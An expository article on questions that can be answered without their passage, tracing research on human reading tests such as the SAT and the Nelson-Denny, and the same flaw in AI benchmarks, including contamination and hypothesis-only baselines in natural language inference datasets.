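# Questions answerable without the passage: a hidden flaw in language model evaluations

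## When a question can be answered without its passage

A reading comprehension test gives people a text and asks questions about it. Schools and universities use such tests to judge how well people read, and AI developers have borrowed the format to judge how well language models, the programs behind chatbots, understand documents, images, video and sound. A well-informed person or a good guesser can answer some questions without looking at the material, so people who use the scores are often wrong to assume that correct answers came from it. A score based on such questions does not measure reading. Education researchers knew of the problem by the 1930s and argued about it widely in the 1960s and 1970s, as Liang (2019) recounts in *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension*. It has since reappeared in tests for AI models.

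An invented example shows how the flaw works. The passage (the word covers any material a question is about, so it could equally be a photograph or a recording) runs as follows:

> Every autumn, as insects and seeds grow scarce, thousands of geese and waders leave Marram Point for the south. Volunteers count them from a hide on the marsh. Last October the warden, Ines Dahl, delayed the count by two days. The sky was clear and all nine volunteers had turned up on time, but the tide had carried off the footbridge, and Dahl would not let anyone wade across. About four hundred birds left before the count began.

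Two questions follow it.

Why do many birds fly south in winter?

- A. To lay their eggs
- B. To find food
- C. To sleep until spring
- D. To teach their young to fly

Why did the warden delay the count?

- A. Fog hid the marsh
- B. The volunteers came late
- C. The footbridge was gone
- D. The telescopes broke

Most adults could answer the question about flying south without the passage, even though the passage contains the answer. (The options leave out "To escape the cold", which many people would expect, because it would be half right. Birds move south mainly because food runs short, according to Cornell Lab's *The Basics of Bird Migration* (2007), but cold plays some part.) Readers do need the passage to answer the question about the warden, because Ines Dahl exists only there and all four options are ordinary reasons for a late start. If anything, a guesser would pick the fog.

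A question together with its options and correct answer is called an item, and the three wrong options are called distractors. Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, which is the chance level for both items.

An adult who knows a little about birds gets both items right when she has the passage, the questions and the options, so her full score is 100%. Developers usually publish the full score for a benchmark, a standard set of items on which they compare models. Without the passage, she still gets the migration item right and has one chance in four on the warden item, so her no-passage score will average (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 62.5%. Her options-only score is what she gets when she sees neither the passage nor the questions. She might still do a little better than chance, because the migration item's options (eggs, food, sleep and flying lessons) suggest a question about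 animals, and food is a reasonable guess for why an animal does anything. The warden item's options, four mishaps on a marsh, don't help her guess.

If half the items on a long test are like the first and half are like the second, a model with a full score of 62.5% might not have used any of the passages.

The two items differ in passage dependence. Liang takes the usual definition from Powers and Wilson's *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993): the extent to which success on the questions depends on having read the accompanying passages. The warden item is passage-dependent because nobody can answer it reliably without the passage, while the migration item is passage-independent. Many items fall in between, where a sensible person can rule out one or two options without the passage but needs it to choose between the other two.

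A passage-dependent item can require background knowledge, as long as that knowledge is not enough by itself to answer it. In most accounts of reading that Liang reviews, background knowledge plays a large part in comprehension. Even for the warden item, the reader has to know what a warden is and see why a missing footbridge would keep people from a hide on a marsh.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score, so it is a property of the interpretation, not the test. A right answer on the migration item is reasonable evidence that someone knows a little natural history, but very poor evidence that they read the paragraph about Marram Point. AI benchmarks often lack such evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured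 what it was supposed to.

### Five routes to a right answer

A test taker without the passage can reach the right answer in five ways.

1. General knowledge: the test taker already knows the answer, as most adults know why birds fly south.
2. Cues in the question or options: the wording points to the right option or rules out wrong ones, as it would if "The footbridge was gone" ran to two careful lines while the distractors stayed at three or four words.
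3. Information pooled from other items: one question gives away the answer to another. "How long did the footbridge take to repair?" would give away the warden item.
4. Memory of the test itself: the test taker has met the item before, as a model has if its training data include a web page with these questions and their answers.
5. Luck: one blind guess in four at the warden's reason comes out right.

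General knowledge and cues are hard to separate. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) discusses a real item from a set of English exams for Chinese students, "Mina's sister's name is", with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. The options contain a cue, but only someone who knows which names are usually male can use it to rule out David and raise the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. Liusie and colleagues count both general knowledge and cues as "world knowledge", and they have some evidence that it is a real and general skill. They trained a model on the exam items with every passage removed, then tested it on a separate set of questions about everyday situations, also without passages. It got 54% right, against a chance level of 25%. Quirks in how one group of people wrote the exams would not help that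 much on a different set of questions.

Some cues work even without the question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe an item whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A test taker might pick the soda can because it is the only drink listed. Or they might notice that the other three do not break down, infer that the missing question is probably about recycling, and pick the soda can for that reason. Balepur and colleagues see the odd-one-out guess as a flaw in the item but worry much less about the reconstruction, since someone who recovers the question and then answers it has done roughly what the item requires. That seems right for the tests they audit, which mostly have no passage, but it does not hold for a reading test, because someone can work out the missing question and answer it from general knowledge without reading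 the passage.

A writer who checks items one at a time will never see pooling. When Powers and Wilson gave able American secondary-school students sets of SAT-style reading questions without the passages (the SAT is a US college admissions test), pooling was the main strategy the students reported. They chose answers that fitted the other questions and reconstructed the theme of the missing passage from the whole set. They were also more likely to get an item right this way than by any of the other strategies.

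A model may remember a test because the items or their answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. Balepur and colleagues count a page as contaminating an item only if it reproduces the item, so a page explaining why birds migrate does not contaminate the migration item. By that standard, they found that 47% of TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions on which people hold false beliefs, was already online.

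Answering without the passage is harder to distinguish from contamination when the passage is a public document. A model that has memorised a company's annual report can answer questions about it with the report withheld, even if the model never saw the test. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built on collections of documents, counts this as contamination too. Its researchers put every question to six leading models with no documents and told them to guess when unsure. They then separated the right answers that chance would explain from those that required recalling a name, a date or a value. Chance would explain right answers to only about 3% of the questions. It came entirely from yes/no and two-choice questions, which a random guess gets right half the time, so these must have made up about 6% of the set. The chance level therefore depends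 on question format, and it is close to zero when a model has to write out a specific fact.

### What the score should show

An evaluator first has to decide what claim the score is meant to support, because that determines whether the migration item is faulty.

Suppose a company wants to claim that its model answers questions from the contracts its customers upload. This is a claim about grounded comprehension, which means getting the answer from the supplied passage rather than from memory or cues in the question. Only passage-dependent items can support it, because items the model can answer without the contract add to its score whether or not it uses the contract.

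If the company instead wants to claim that its model knows a lot about birds, the migration item is fine and would be better without the passage. Google's FACTS suite tests knowledge and reading separately. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe one test of 2,104 factual questions that models answer from memory, appropriately with no document, and another that checks whether a long answer sticks to a document the model is given.

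The results show why mixing the two is risky. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the document test and 30.7% on the memory test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The tests use different kinds of question and different grading, so comparing a score on one with a score on the other means little. But the models' ranking reverses between the two tests. A "reading" benchmark full of items like the one about flying south could rank o3 above a model that was much better at sticking to a document.

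A claim about expert work with documents may allow a model to use both the passage and outside knowledge. Cheng and colleagues give analyzing financial reports as a typical use that needs both. In one item from their image test, the model sees a photograph of a locomotive and is asked what it is and what year it was introduced. The model needs the photograph to identify the locomotive, and can read the number 2203 on its front, but it has to recall the year, 1949. The item is both passage-dependent and knowledge-dependent, which is what an evaluator wants for a claim about this kind of work.

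A test meant to measure both prior knowledge and reading can still contain bad questions. A good financial analyst uses knowledge of the industry to interpret a company's report, but takes last year's revenue from the report itself, because a figure recalled from memory will be wrong if the company has restated it. So an evaluator who claims to test both has to say which part of the answer may come from memory and which has to come from the document.

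Bean and colleagues recommend that when a benchmark needs world knowledge but does not aim to measure it, evaluators test that knowledge directly and adjust the scores, so that a model is not marked down for lacking it. By the same reasoning, a model should not get credit for reading a passage when it answered from prior knowledge.

### Why language models make this harder

Whether a question depends on its passage is partly a matter of what the reader already knows. People who write reading tests for children can rely on the children not knowing much. A six-year-old may have no idea why birds fly south, so the migration item works as a test of her reading because she has to find the line about insects and seeds. Liusie and colleagues similarly note, in discussing their own method, that an exam may be meant for candidates who can be assumed to lack some specific knowledge.

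Unlike that six-year-old, language models have taken in much of the public internet, and each generation knows more. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions answered from memory, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a rise from 54.5% to 72.1% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A question that models couldn't answer without its passage when it was written may be answerable without it two models later. This problem is worst for benchmarks built on news, public filings and encyclopedia articles, because developers train new models on that kind of material.

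The same breadth makes models useful for finding weak items in tests meant for people. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes this for reading tests in general, and tries it on 79 items from PIRLS, an international study of children's reading, by having language models answer with the 12 passages hidden. Models will flag some items that no ten-year-old could answer without the passage, so the people who run a children's test need to review flagged items before removing any. This strictness is appropriate for a benchmark that will only test models.

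The share of a document benchmark that a model can answer from memory varies, but it can be large even when the subject is obscure. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests models on documents that change over time, where the model has to work out which version of a provision applied on a given date. Models answered 33.9% of the items correctly with no document, even though such details should be hard to remember. They got another 37.0% right when given the correct document, and got the remaining 29.2% wrong even with it. Only the 37.0% clearly shows that the document helped, and a reader who saw only the combined score could not separate it from the 33.9%.

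## What tests of human readers showed

Researchers can test whether people need a passage by giving them the questions without it and comparing their scores with chance. According to Liang, who reviews most of the early work, Preston did this first, in 1964, with 128 college freshmen and 30 five-option questions. The students averaged 8.34 correct answers, or about 28%, compared with the six, or 20%, expected from blind guessing. The difference is too large to put down to luck, but it is modest. A student who knew three of the answers and guessed at the other 27 would have done about as well.

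An average like this doesn't show where the extra points come from. Everyone may have been able to rule out an option on some items, or three of the items may have been as easy as the one about birds flying south. In 1972 Pyrczak proposed judging each item separately, by comparing the share of people who get it right without the passage to the share expected from guessing.

Pyrczak's 1974 experiment used "main idea" questions, which ask what a paragraph is mostly about. The 71 students, from an inner-city secondary school, answered them without seeing the paragraphs. If they had all guessed blindly, they would have averaged 4.5 right answers, and about half of them would have beaten that figure. Instead, 64 did. Pyrczak had given half of the students a hint, with an example, that the right option is often more general than the others, but they did not do significantly better than the rest.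 Liang suggests that the students had already learned such tricks. They may have managed without being taught, though, because a main idea has to be broad enough to cover a paragraph's details, and the wrong options are often those details.

Tuinman's study of 1973–74 was far larger, with 9,451 children in fourth, fifth and sixth grade (roughly ages nine to twelve) and five major standardised reading tests. Average scores without the passages ranged from 32% to 50%, where guessing among four options would have given 25%. A child who knew one answer in three and guessed the rest would score 50% on average, and one who knew about one in eleven would score 32%.

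The fourth-graders did best on the passage-independent items, although they were the youngest and presumably knew the least. Liang suspects poor test design. Another explanation may be that the younger children took easier versions of the tests, because questions simple enough for a nine-year-old to read can often be answered from everyday knowledge.

Tuinman objected that Pyrczak's measure left out how people do when they have the passage, and replaced it with an index that compares scores with and without the passage on each item. Scherich and Hanna used this index in 1977 to pick out weak items in a field test of the Nelson Reading Skills Test with about 1,600 pupils. One part of the test booklet had passages and another had only the questions. They found many weak items, but by Liang's account some pupils were not answering from general knowledge at all; the items were so hard that having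 the passage didn't help. The index cannot distinguish an item that everybody can answer without the passage from one that hardly anybody can answer with it.

Researchers also found that some kinds of question need the passage less than others. In 1980 Duffelmeyer tested 80 children, from first to eighth grade, and found that about 67% of factual questions depended on the passage but only about half of inferential ones. A factual answer, such as a lost footbridge, could have been almost anything, while the answer to an inferential question usually has to make sense, so a test taker can look for the most sensible option. In 1976 Pyrczak found that students could answer most questions about a word's meaning in context without the context, presumably because they knew the word. Four decades later, Liang's own experiment with 343 secondary-school students in Guangzhou also found that factual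 questions needed the passage more than inferential ones, and that questions about main ideas and word meanings needed it least.

The kind of passage matters too. The Guangzhou students depended on the passage more for stories than for expository texts. Sparfeldt and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012, when they gave 764 fourth-graders items from PIRLS. Without the text, the children did no better than chance on two stories but beat chance on an informational text. They never beat chance when they saw only the options, so their success on the informational text did not come from the options alone.

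### The dispute over the SAT

The same finding caused much more trouble for the SAT because college admissions were at stake. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reported two experiments with 197 college students, who scored well above chance without the passages. Liang describes a comparison in which 61 undergraduates answered questions with the passages, without them, or without them after 15 minutes of coaching. All three groups scored well above chance, and the coaching made no significant difference.

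Katz and colleagues found that the students who did best without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores. Similarly, among the items belonging to one passage, those that were hard without it tended to be hard for ordinary test takers. These correlations were more damaging than the scores. If everyone could gain the same few points without the passages, applicants' ranking would not change and colleges could ignore the problem. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task depended substantially on things that had nothing to do with understanding the passages.

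These correlations could also arise because people who read well usually know a lot of words and reason well about language. Such people would do better on both tasks even if scores on the real test depended mostly on understanding the passages.

Powers and Wilson found that students who worked without the passages mostly pooled information across the questions in a set, which were like those planned for the revised SAT of 1994. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that the 350 secondary-school juniors who worked without passages beat chance but did worse than 10,000 students who had taken the questions with passages in earlier trials. On some items the gap was as much as 21 percentage points.

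The largest gap between the two groups was only 21 points, but Powers and Wilson had chosen verbally able students for the no-passage group. If the 10,000 who had the passages were a more ordinary mix, the study compares strong readers without passages to average readers with them, so it understates how much the passages would have helped the strong readers.

#### Is guessing from the questions a kind of reading?

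Powers and Wilson described the other strategies as less "construct-relevant", meaning less closely related to what the test is supposed to measure. This implies that pooling is fairly closely related to it. A student who sees five questions about a missing passage has to understand them, notice what they have in common, form an idea of the text they came from and check each option against that idea. Readers do much the same with the sentences of an ordinary text.

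Powers and Leung (1995) published the strategy findings in a journal article, *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages*. By Liang's account, they found that students relied heavily on reasoning rather than background knowledge, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed. Powers (1995) used the same data to compare male and female students in *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, and found that their scores and approaches were similar. The title suggests that Powers by then regarded answering without the passages as a verbal reasoning task in its own right.

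This view is partly right. People who read badly won't get far by reconstructing a passage from its questions, so success does reflect some verbal ability. But a college looking at a reading score wants to know whether the applicant can follow several hundred words of someone else's argument, including parts that are dull or surprising. Reconstruction works best when the passage is predictable and fails when the author takes an unusual position, which is when careful reading matters most. A test that gives equal credit for reconstruction and reading will also favour quick reasoners over slow, careful readers.

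#### The defence and the reply

Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, defended the SAT on different grounds. They didn't deny that students could answer without the passages, but they studied what makes an item hard when students do have the passage. Features of the passages should predict which items are hard if students were using the passages, whereas features of the questions and options should predict this if students were getting their answers from those.

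Freedle and Kostin had 65 candidate features, 46 describing the passages and 19 describing the questions. They ran stepwise regressions, which add one predictor at a time and keep those that improve the prediction. Passage features accounted for a substantial part of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and question features accounted for little. Sorrells and Britton (1997), in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, add that many of the useful predictors described overlap between passage and question, such as an answer option that shares words with the passage. Only one of eight significant predictors was purely about the question. Freedle and Kostin also thought it unlikely that students in a real exam would answer without using the passages in front of them.

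This is decent evidence that students use the passages, but weaker evidence that they need them. A dense passage can make an item harder even if a third of students would get the item right without the passage. Also, a stepwise procedure choosing among 65 features will usually find some that fit by luck, unless the set of items is very large. The claim about real exams is also somewhat uncertain, because Viadero reports that half of the students in Powers and Wilson's study said skipping the passages might help if time was short, though most of them still recommended reading.

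Katz and Lautenschlager (1995), in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, answered that they had not exaggerated the role of factors outside the passage. Their main new evidence, as Sorrells and Britton summarise it, was that students without the passage preferred the right answer on more than 60% of the items. The distractors should have been plausible enough to attract at least as many of these students as the right answer.

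That standard is strict. With four or five options, the right answer can be the most popular choice even if fewer than a third of students pick it, and such an item may still depend mostly on its passage. But the finding shows that the problem went well beyond a few bad items. On most items, the writers had made the right answer look a little better than the wrong ones.

#### What happens when people see several questions together

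The strongest part of the defence came two years after the first, in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996). Freedle and Kostin reanalysed several studies and added new data, which showed that people guessed a larger share of questions correctly when they saw more of the questions about the same missing passage together. Seeing more questions together also strengthened the correlation between an item's difficulty without the passage and its difficulty with it.

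Freedle and Kostin concluded that items look more guessable when experimenters hand out whole sets of questions than they would one by one. They also concluded that the correlation rises because people look for a coherent theme, with or without the passage. So the correlation that Katz and colleagues had used against the test became evidence in its favour. Even so, Freedle and Kostin concluded only that the SAT reading test was "probably" consistent with a valid one.

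The first conclusion needs care because real test takers also saw the questions in sets, so any gain from pooling in the experiment was also available to guessers in the exam. Freedle and Kostin show where some of the no-passage score comes from, but the test's designers could have removed it and hadn't.

Pooling information across related questions does not fully explain these scores either. In a 1991 experiment that Liang describes, Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager gave 126 undergraduates SAT main-idea questions without the passages. Students who got the questions in a scrambled order, intended to keep them from using information in related questions, did about as well as the others and still beat chance. The two results may be compatible, because a main-idea question often has one option that looks broader than the rest, which helps a guesser even when the question stands alone. Sorrells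 and Britton cite the same group's finding that one item gives information about another on 25% of SAT items. So pooling matters for a good number of items, but many others could be guessed without it.

#### What each side established

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, Katz, Johnson and Pohl (1999) gave students two forms of the revised SAT with and without the passages. Students without passages again did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with their SAT verbal scores. The researchers judged more than 60% of the items flawed and concluded that performance was "primarily" associated with factors unrelated to reading the passage.

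They also credited the students' success to outside knowledge, which is less at odds with Powers and Leung than it seems. According to Liang, this outside knowledge included knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the world and skills picked up from taking multiple-choice tests. Some of what Powers and Leung called reasoning would count as such test-taking skills.

Both sides could be right about their data. Suppose that 20% of students would get an item right by guessing, but 45% do so without the passage and 80% with it. Katz and colleagues can point to the 25 points that students gain over guessing without the passage, while Freedle and Kostin can point to the 35 points that the passage adds and show that this gain is smaller when the passage is difficult. A test made up of such items measures both reading and something else.

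On this reading, Katz and his co-authors showed that a right answer on the SAT was not good evidence that a student had understood the passage. They did not show that the passages contributed little, and a high no-passage score and a correlation are not enough to support the word "primarily". Freedle and Kostin showed that the passages affected how students did, but not that students had to understand them.

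Freedle and Kostin had suggested looking for more direct evidence of whether people with high scores have understood the text. Sorrells and Britton tried something close to this with 347 US Air Force recruits, who read 16 passages, eight of them from the SAT. The recruits answered multiple-choice questions and rated how closely pairs of ideas from each passage were related. The researchers compared these ratings with those of experts who had read the same passages, and found that the rating task and the multiple-choice questions measured very similar things. This supports the defence a little, but recruits who already knew the subject could have rated the pairs well without reading, so prior knowledge may have raised both scores. Even the experts got only 82.9% of the SAT questions right, which suggests that the questions called for something besides understanding the passage.

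Much of this may not matter to a college that only wants to predict grades. Verbal ability helps students at college however they show it, and Sorrells and Britton accept that standard reading tests predict fairly well. They suspect this is partly because the scores also reflect accumulated knowledge and skill at multiple-choice tests, which help students on later multiple-choice tests. The validity problem arises when someone treats the same score as a measure of how well a student understands what they read.

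### Tests that diagnose reading disorders

Psychologists use reading tests to decide whether someone has a reading disorder. For this purpose, a test whose questions can be answered without the passage is flawed even if its scores have predictive value, because a person who answers from general knowledge may miss out on help.

The Gray Oral Reading Test has children read stories aloud and answer questions about them. In 2006, Keenan and Betjemann reported that undergraduates who hadn't seen the stories beat chance on 86% of the questions. The researchers then compared children with and without a reading disability. According to Liang, the two groups did equally well on questions that could be answered without the story, but the children with a disability did worse on questions that required it. Each question that doesn't require the story therefore makes the two groups' scores more alike,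 and a test with enough of them will fail to identify children with a reading disability.

The Nelson–Denny Reading Test serves a similar purpose for adults. Coleman and colleagues gave its questions without the passages to 253 typical college students and 26 at risk for a learning disability or attention disorder. The typical students got between 44% and 47% right on the test's two forms, and the at-risk students got 41%. Each question had five options, so guessing would have given 20%. In *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*, Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 115 undergraduates, a quarter of whom had a diagnosed learning disability. On average, they got 16.44 of 38 questions right on one form and 16.97 on the other, where guessing would have given about eight. Students with a diagnosis did about as well as those without.

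Ready and colleagues also gave the students an intelligence test. Students with verbal comprehension scores above 120 (roughly the top tenth of the population) got 18 or 19 questions right without the passages, while those who scored 100 or below got 13 or 14. A bright student could therefore do well enough to hide a real reading disorder. The Law School Admission Council relied on Nelson–Denny scores when deciding who should have extra time on its entrance exam, so such a student could be wrongly refused it.

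Ready and colleagues limit their conclusions because they never gave the test with its passages and so could not show that it works less well for able students under normal conditions. They also raise the opposite possibility, that weak readers rely more on what they already know because they find the passage so hard to read.

Without the passages, students got more than half of the science questions right, but only about 30% of the humanities questions. The test's makers had taken the passages from secondary-school and college textbooks. Ready and colleagues suggest that the scores differed because students everywhere learn much the same science, while humanities courses vary more. They recommend taking passages from newly written fiction, which nobody will have seen before.

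Their results also give a reason not to rely too much on question type. On one form, students without the passages did better on interpretive questions than on literal ones, as Duffelmeyer would have predicted. On the other form, the difference was not significant.

Some publishers did respond. PAR, which sells psychological tests, advertises the fifth edition of the Gray test as having completely revised comprehension questions, and says that studies show them to be passage-dependent. The questions are now open-ended, which removes any cues in the answer options and makes blind guessing nearly useless. But someone who already knows why birds fly south can still write down the answer, so the format doesn't ensure passage dependence, as PAR says it does. In 2017 Charland and colleagues gave 39 undergraduates three common reading tests without the passages, and Liang reports that the students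 did better than chance on the open-ended questions too.

### Readers working in a second language

Teachers and students in China commonly believed that students could pass the reading section of the College English Test, a national exam for university students, without reading carefully. Cheng and Gao (2002), in *Passage Dependence in Standardized Reading Comprehension*, found this belief mostly wrong, because students needed the passages to answer most of the questions. Two groups who worked without the passages scored 39.91% and 28.89%. Both scores are above chance, but the lower one is only about four points above it if the questions had four options.

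A few items were still very poor. Without the passages, the students got one of them right 94% of the time and another 88%. No one could tell from an overall score of 29% or 40% that such items existed.

Another test for learners of English, the Michigan Test of English Language Proficiency, also did fairly well. Connor and Read gave it to 30 native and 30 non-native speakers, half of them without the passages. Liang reports that only two items had a very low dependence index.

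Liang sees a general difference between first-language and second-language research, and vocabulary is a plausible reason for it. The official specification for the English test in Liang's study sets the expected vocabulary at 3,000 to 3,500 words, while fluent native speakers leave secondary school knowing about 40,000. Someone who struggles to read the questions cannot learn much from them. Second-language readers may also lack the cultural knowledge that makes one option look more likely than another.

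But the difference is not reliable. Perkins and Jones (1985), in *Measuring Passage Contribution in ESL Reading Comprehension*, gave 44 foreign undergraduates two reading tests, first without the passages and then with them. Taking the passages away lowered the students' scores by only 25% on one test and 13% on the other, according to Liang. Foreign students already at university may know enough English, and enough about the world, to answer questions without the passages as native speakers do. Half of Connor and Read's test takers were native speakers, so the Michigan test may simply have had better questions.

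### Why the flaw lasted

By 1977 researchers had shown that the flaw was common, developed an index for finding weak items and field-tested it. In 1993 the publisher of the Nelson–Denny reading test released an edition whose questions students could answer correctly at twice the rate of chance without reading the passages.

*Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* says that publishers have not universally adopted checks for passage dependence, despite calls for them. Cost is one reason. Test developers already try out new questions on students who have the passages, but to check passage dependence they also need students who don't, and enough of them to give a usable figure for every question. The paper says the strongest form of the check needs larger field tests, and it proposes language models as a cheaper substitute. PAR says multiple-choice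 questions are popular because they are easy to write and familiar to everyone who takes them.

The usual statistics don't reveal the problem either. A developer normally keeps an item if people with high total scores tend to get it right and people with low scores tend to get it wrong. A passage-independent item can easily meet this standard, because Katz and colleagues found that people who are good at answering without the passage mostly do well on the whole test too. Sorrells and Britton cite a complaint that test makers focused on prediction and gave little thought to what goes on in a reader's mind. Someone who judges a reading test by how well it predicts grades has no particular reason to try it without the passages.

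Researchers also disagreed about whether anything was wrong. A publisher could find respectable researchers on both sides of the SAT dispute, and much of the defence came from the Educational Testing Service, which administered the SAT and had an interest in the outcome. Interest in the subject came and went, too. Liang notes that research dropped sharply during the 1980s, when the findings of the previous decade might have changed how people wrote tests.

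Old tests also stay in use for a long time. Adults who want extra time in an exam need recent evidence of a reading disorder. In 2013 the Nelson–Denny was one of the few tests with long passages and norms for adults, so psychologists who knew about its faults had little else to use. Twenty years after its publication, Ready and colleagues were still calling for a major revision.

The SAT eventually stopped asking several questions about each passage, but for another reason. Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, explain that the College Board, which owns the test, wanted a format that suited adaptive testing on many kinds of device. Since the move to digital testing in 2023 and 2024, students have read 54 passages of 25 to 150 words and answered one question on each. They can no longer use other questions to work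 out what a missing passage said, though general knowledge and cues in the answer options can still help them.

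## Hypothesis-only and question-only baselines

Language researchers found the same flaw in datasets they had built for computers. In one of these, the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In 2017 Schwartz and colleagues got the best results reported until then with a classifier that ignored the story and used only the writing style of the endings, as Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) recount in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Researchers call the score of a model that gets only part of the input a partial-input baseline. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, where the passage is usually a single sentence.

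The task is natural language inference. A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced a collection of about 570,000 such pairs, usually known as SNLI. About 2,500 people wrote the hypotheses through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. They saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions included this example:

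- Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
- Entailment: There are animals outdoors.
- Neutral: Some puppies are running to catch a stick.
- Contradiction: The pets are sitting on a couch.

The task should be impossible without the premise. "There are animals outdoors" is true of dogs in a field, false of an empty street, and possibly true of two people laughing at something out of view. Every caption gets one hypothesis of each kind, so the three labels are equally common, and a classifier without access to the premise should be right about a third of the time. Researchers usually compare it with the majority-class baseline, the score from giving every item the most common label, which is 34.3% on SNLI's test set.

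Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tried this with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies texts by their words and pairs of neighbouring words. Trained on the hypotheses alone, it got 67.0%, about what someone would get by knowing half of the labels and guessing the rest. They also tested it on MultiNLI, a dataset built by the same method from ten genres of writing and speech (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2018, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). There fastText got 53.9% on genres that were in its training data and 52.3% on genres that weren't, while always choosing the most common label would get about 35%.

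The students who answered SAT questions without the passages could use knowledge from years of schooling. A program that counts words has almost no general knowledge, and it learned the task only from the training hypotheses and their labels. Its score therefore shows that the labels could be predicted from the wording of the hypotheses.

### How the writing task produces the cues

Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts and trace them to the shortcuts people take when they have to write many sentences quickly. For example, a worker might be given a caption about a woman playing a guitar on a beach.

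The worker first has to write a sentence that is certain to be true, and the safest way is to say less than the caption does. A guitar becomes an instrument, a beach becomes "outdoors" and a woman becomes a person. Some workers apparently just deleted words. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word comes from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others.

To write a neutral hypothesis, one that might be true, the annotator has to add something the caption doesn't settle, such as an adjective (the woman is tall, or sad), a superlative (it is her favorite guitar), or a reason for playing. These additions make neutral hypotheses longer. Their median length is nine tokens, roughly nine words, whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

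To write a false sentence, she can deny the caption with a word like "nobody" or "no". Or she can say that the woman is asleep, which rules out almost any activity and so contradicts almost any caption. Cats also appear in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

All three sentences are correct answers to the task. But when thousands of people make the same choices, each label acquires its own vocabulary. Poliak and colleagues measured this for each word:

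p(label | word) = hypotheses with that word and that label / all hypotheses with that word

If a word were unrelated to the label, this proportion would be about one third for every label. For contradiction, it was 0.88 with "sleeping" and 1 with "Nobody", which appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Phrases can be even more predictive than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report in *HypoNLI* that 96.4% of SNLI hypotheses with the words "in this picture" are entailments and 85.2% of those with "video games" are contradictions. But even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so a classifier has to combine many small clues to reach 67%.

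The instructions probably made these patterns more common. Their example replaces "dogs" with "animals", describes the setting as "outdoors", leaves out the number of dogs, and adds a reason for the puppies to run. Gururangan and colleagues think it primed the workers to make similar changes in their own sentences.

Language models gave away the label more often than the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to label the hypotheses without the premises. BERT got between 86% and 96% right on the machine-written sets and 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses. The word "There", which opens the example of an entailment in the instructions,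 became a sign of entailment in sentences by GPT-4 and Mistral, although it was not one in SNLI. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety. Still, the result suggests that the problem comes from asking for a sentence to fit a given label, rather than from hurried, badly paid writers.

Ordinary quality control did not catch any of this. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five people agreed on 98% of them. But all of these workers had the premise, so their agreement shows that the labels were right but not whether anyone needed the premise to find them. The researchers noticed that a few workers were reusing the same sentence for many captions and told them to stop. That rule would not stop 2,500 workers from each contradicting a caption with a different sentence about someone sleeping.

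### Ten inference datasets

Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. In the other eight, the hypotheses came from automatic methods or existing text, and people, if involved at all, only judged the labels. The figures are for the test sets, except MultiNLI's, which are for its development set.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Approximate pairs | Hypothesis-only | Majority class |
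|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People writing to fit a label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | People writing to fit a label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Automatic word swaps | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
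| MPE | Simplified captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced by nouns | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

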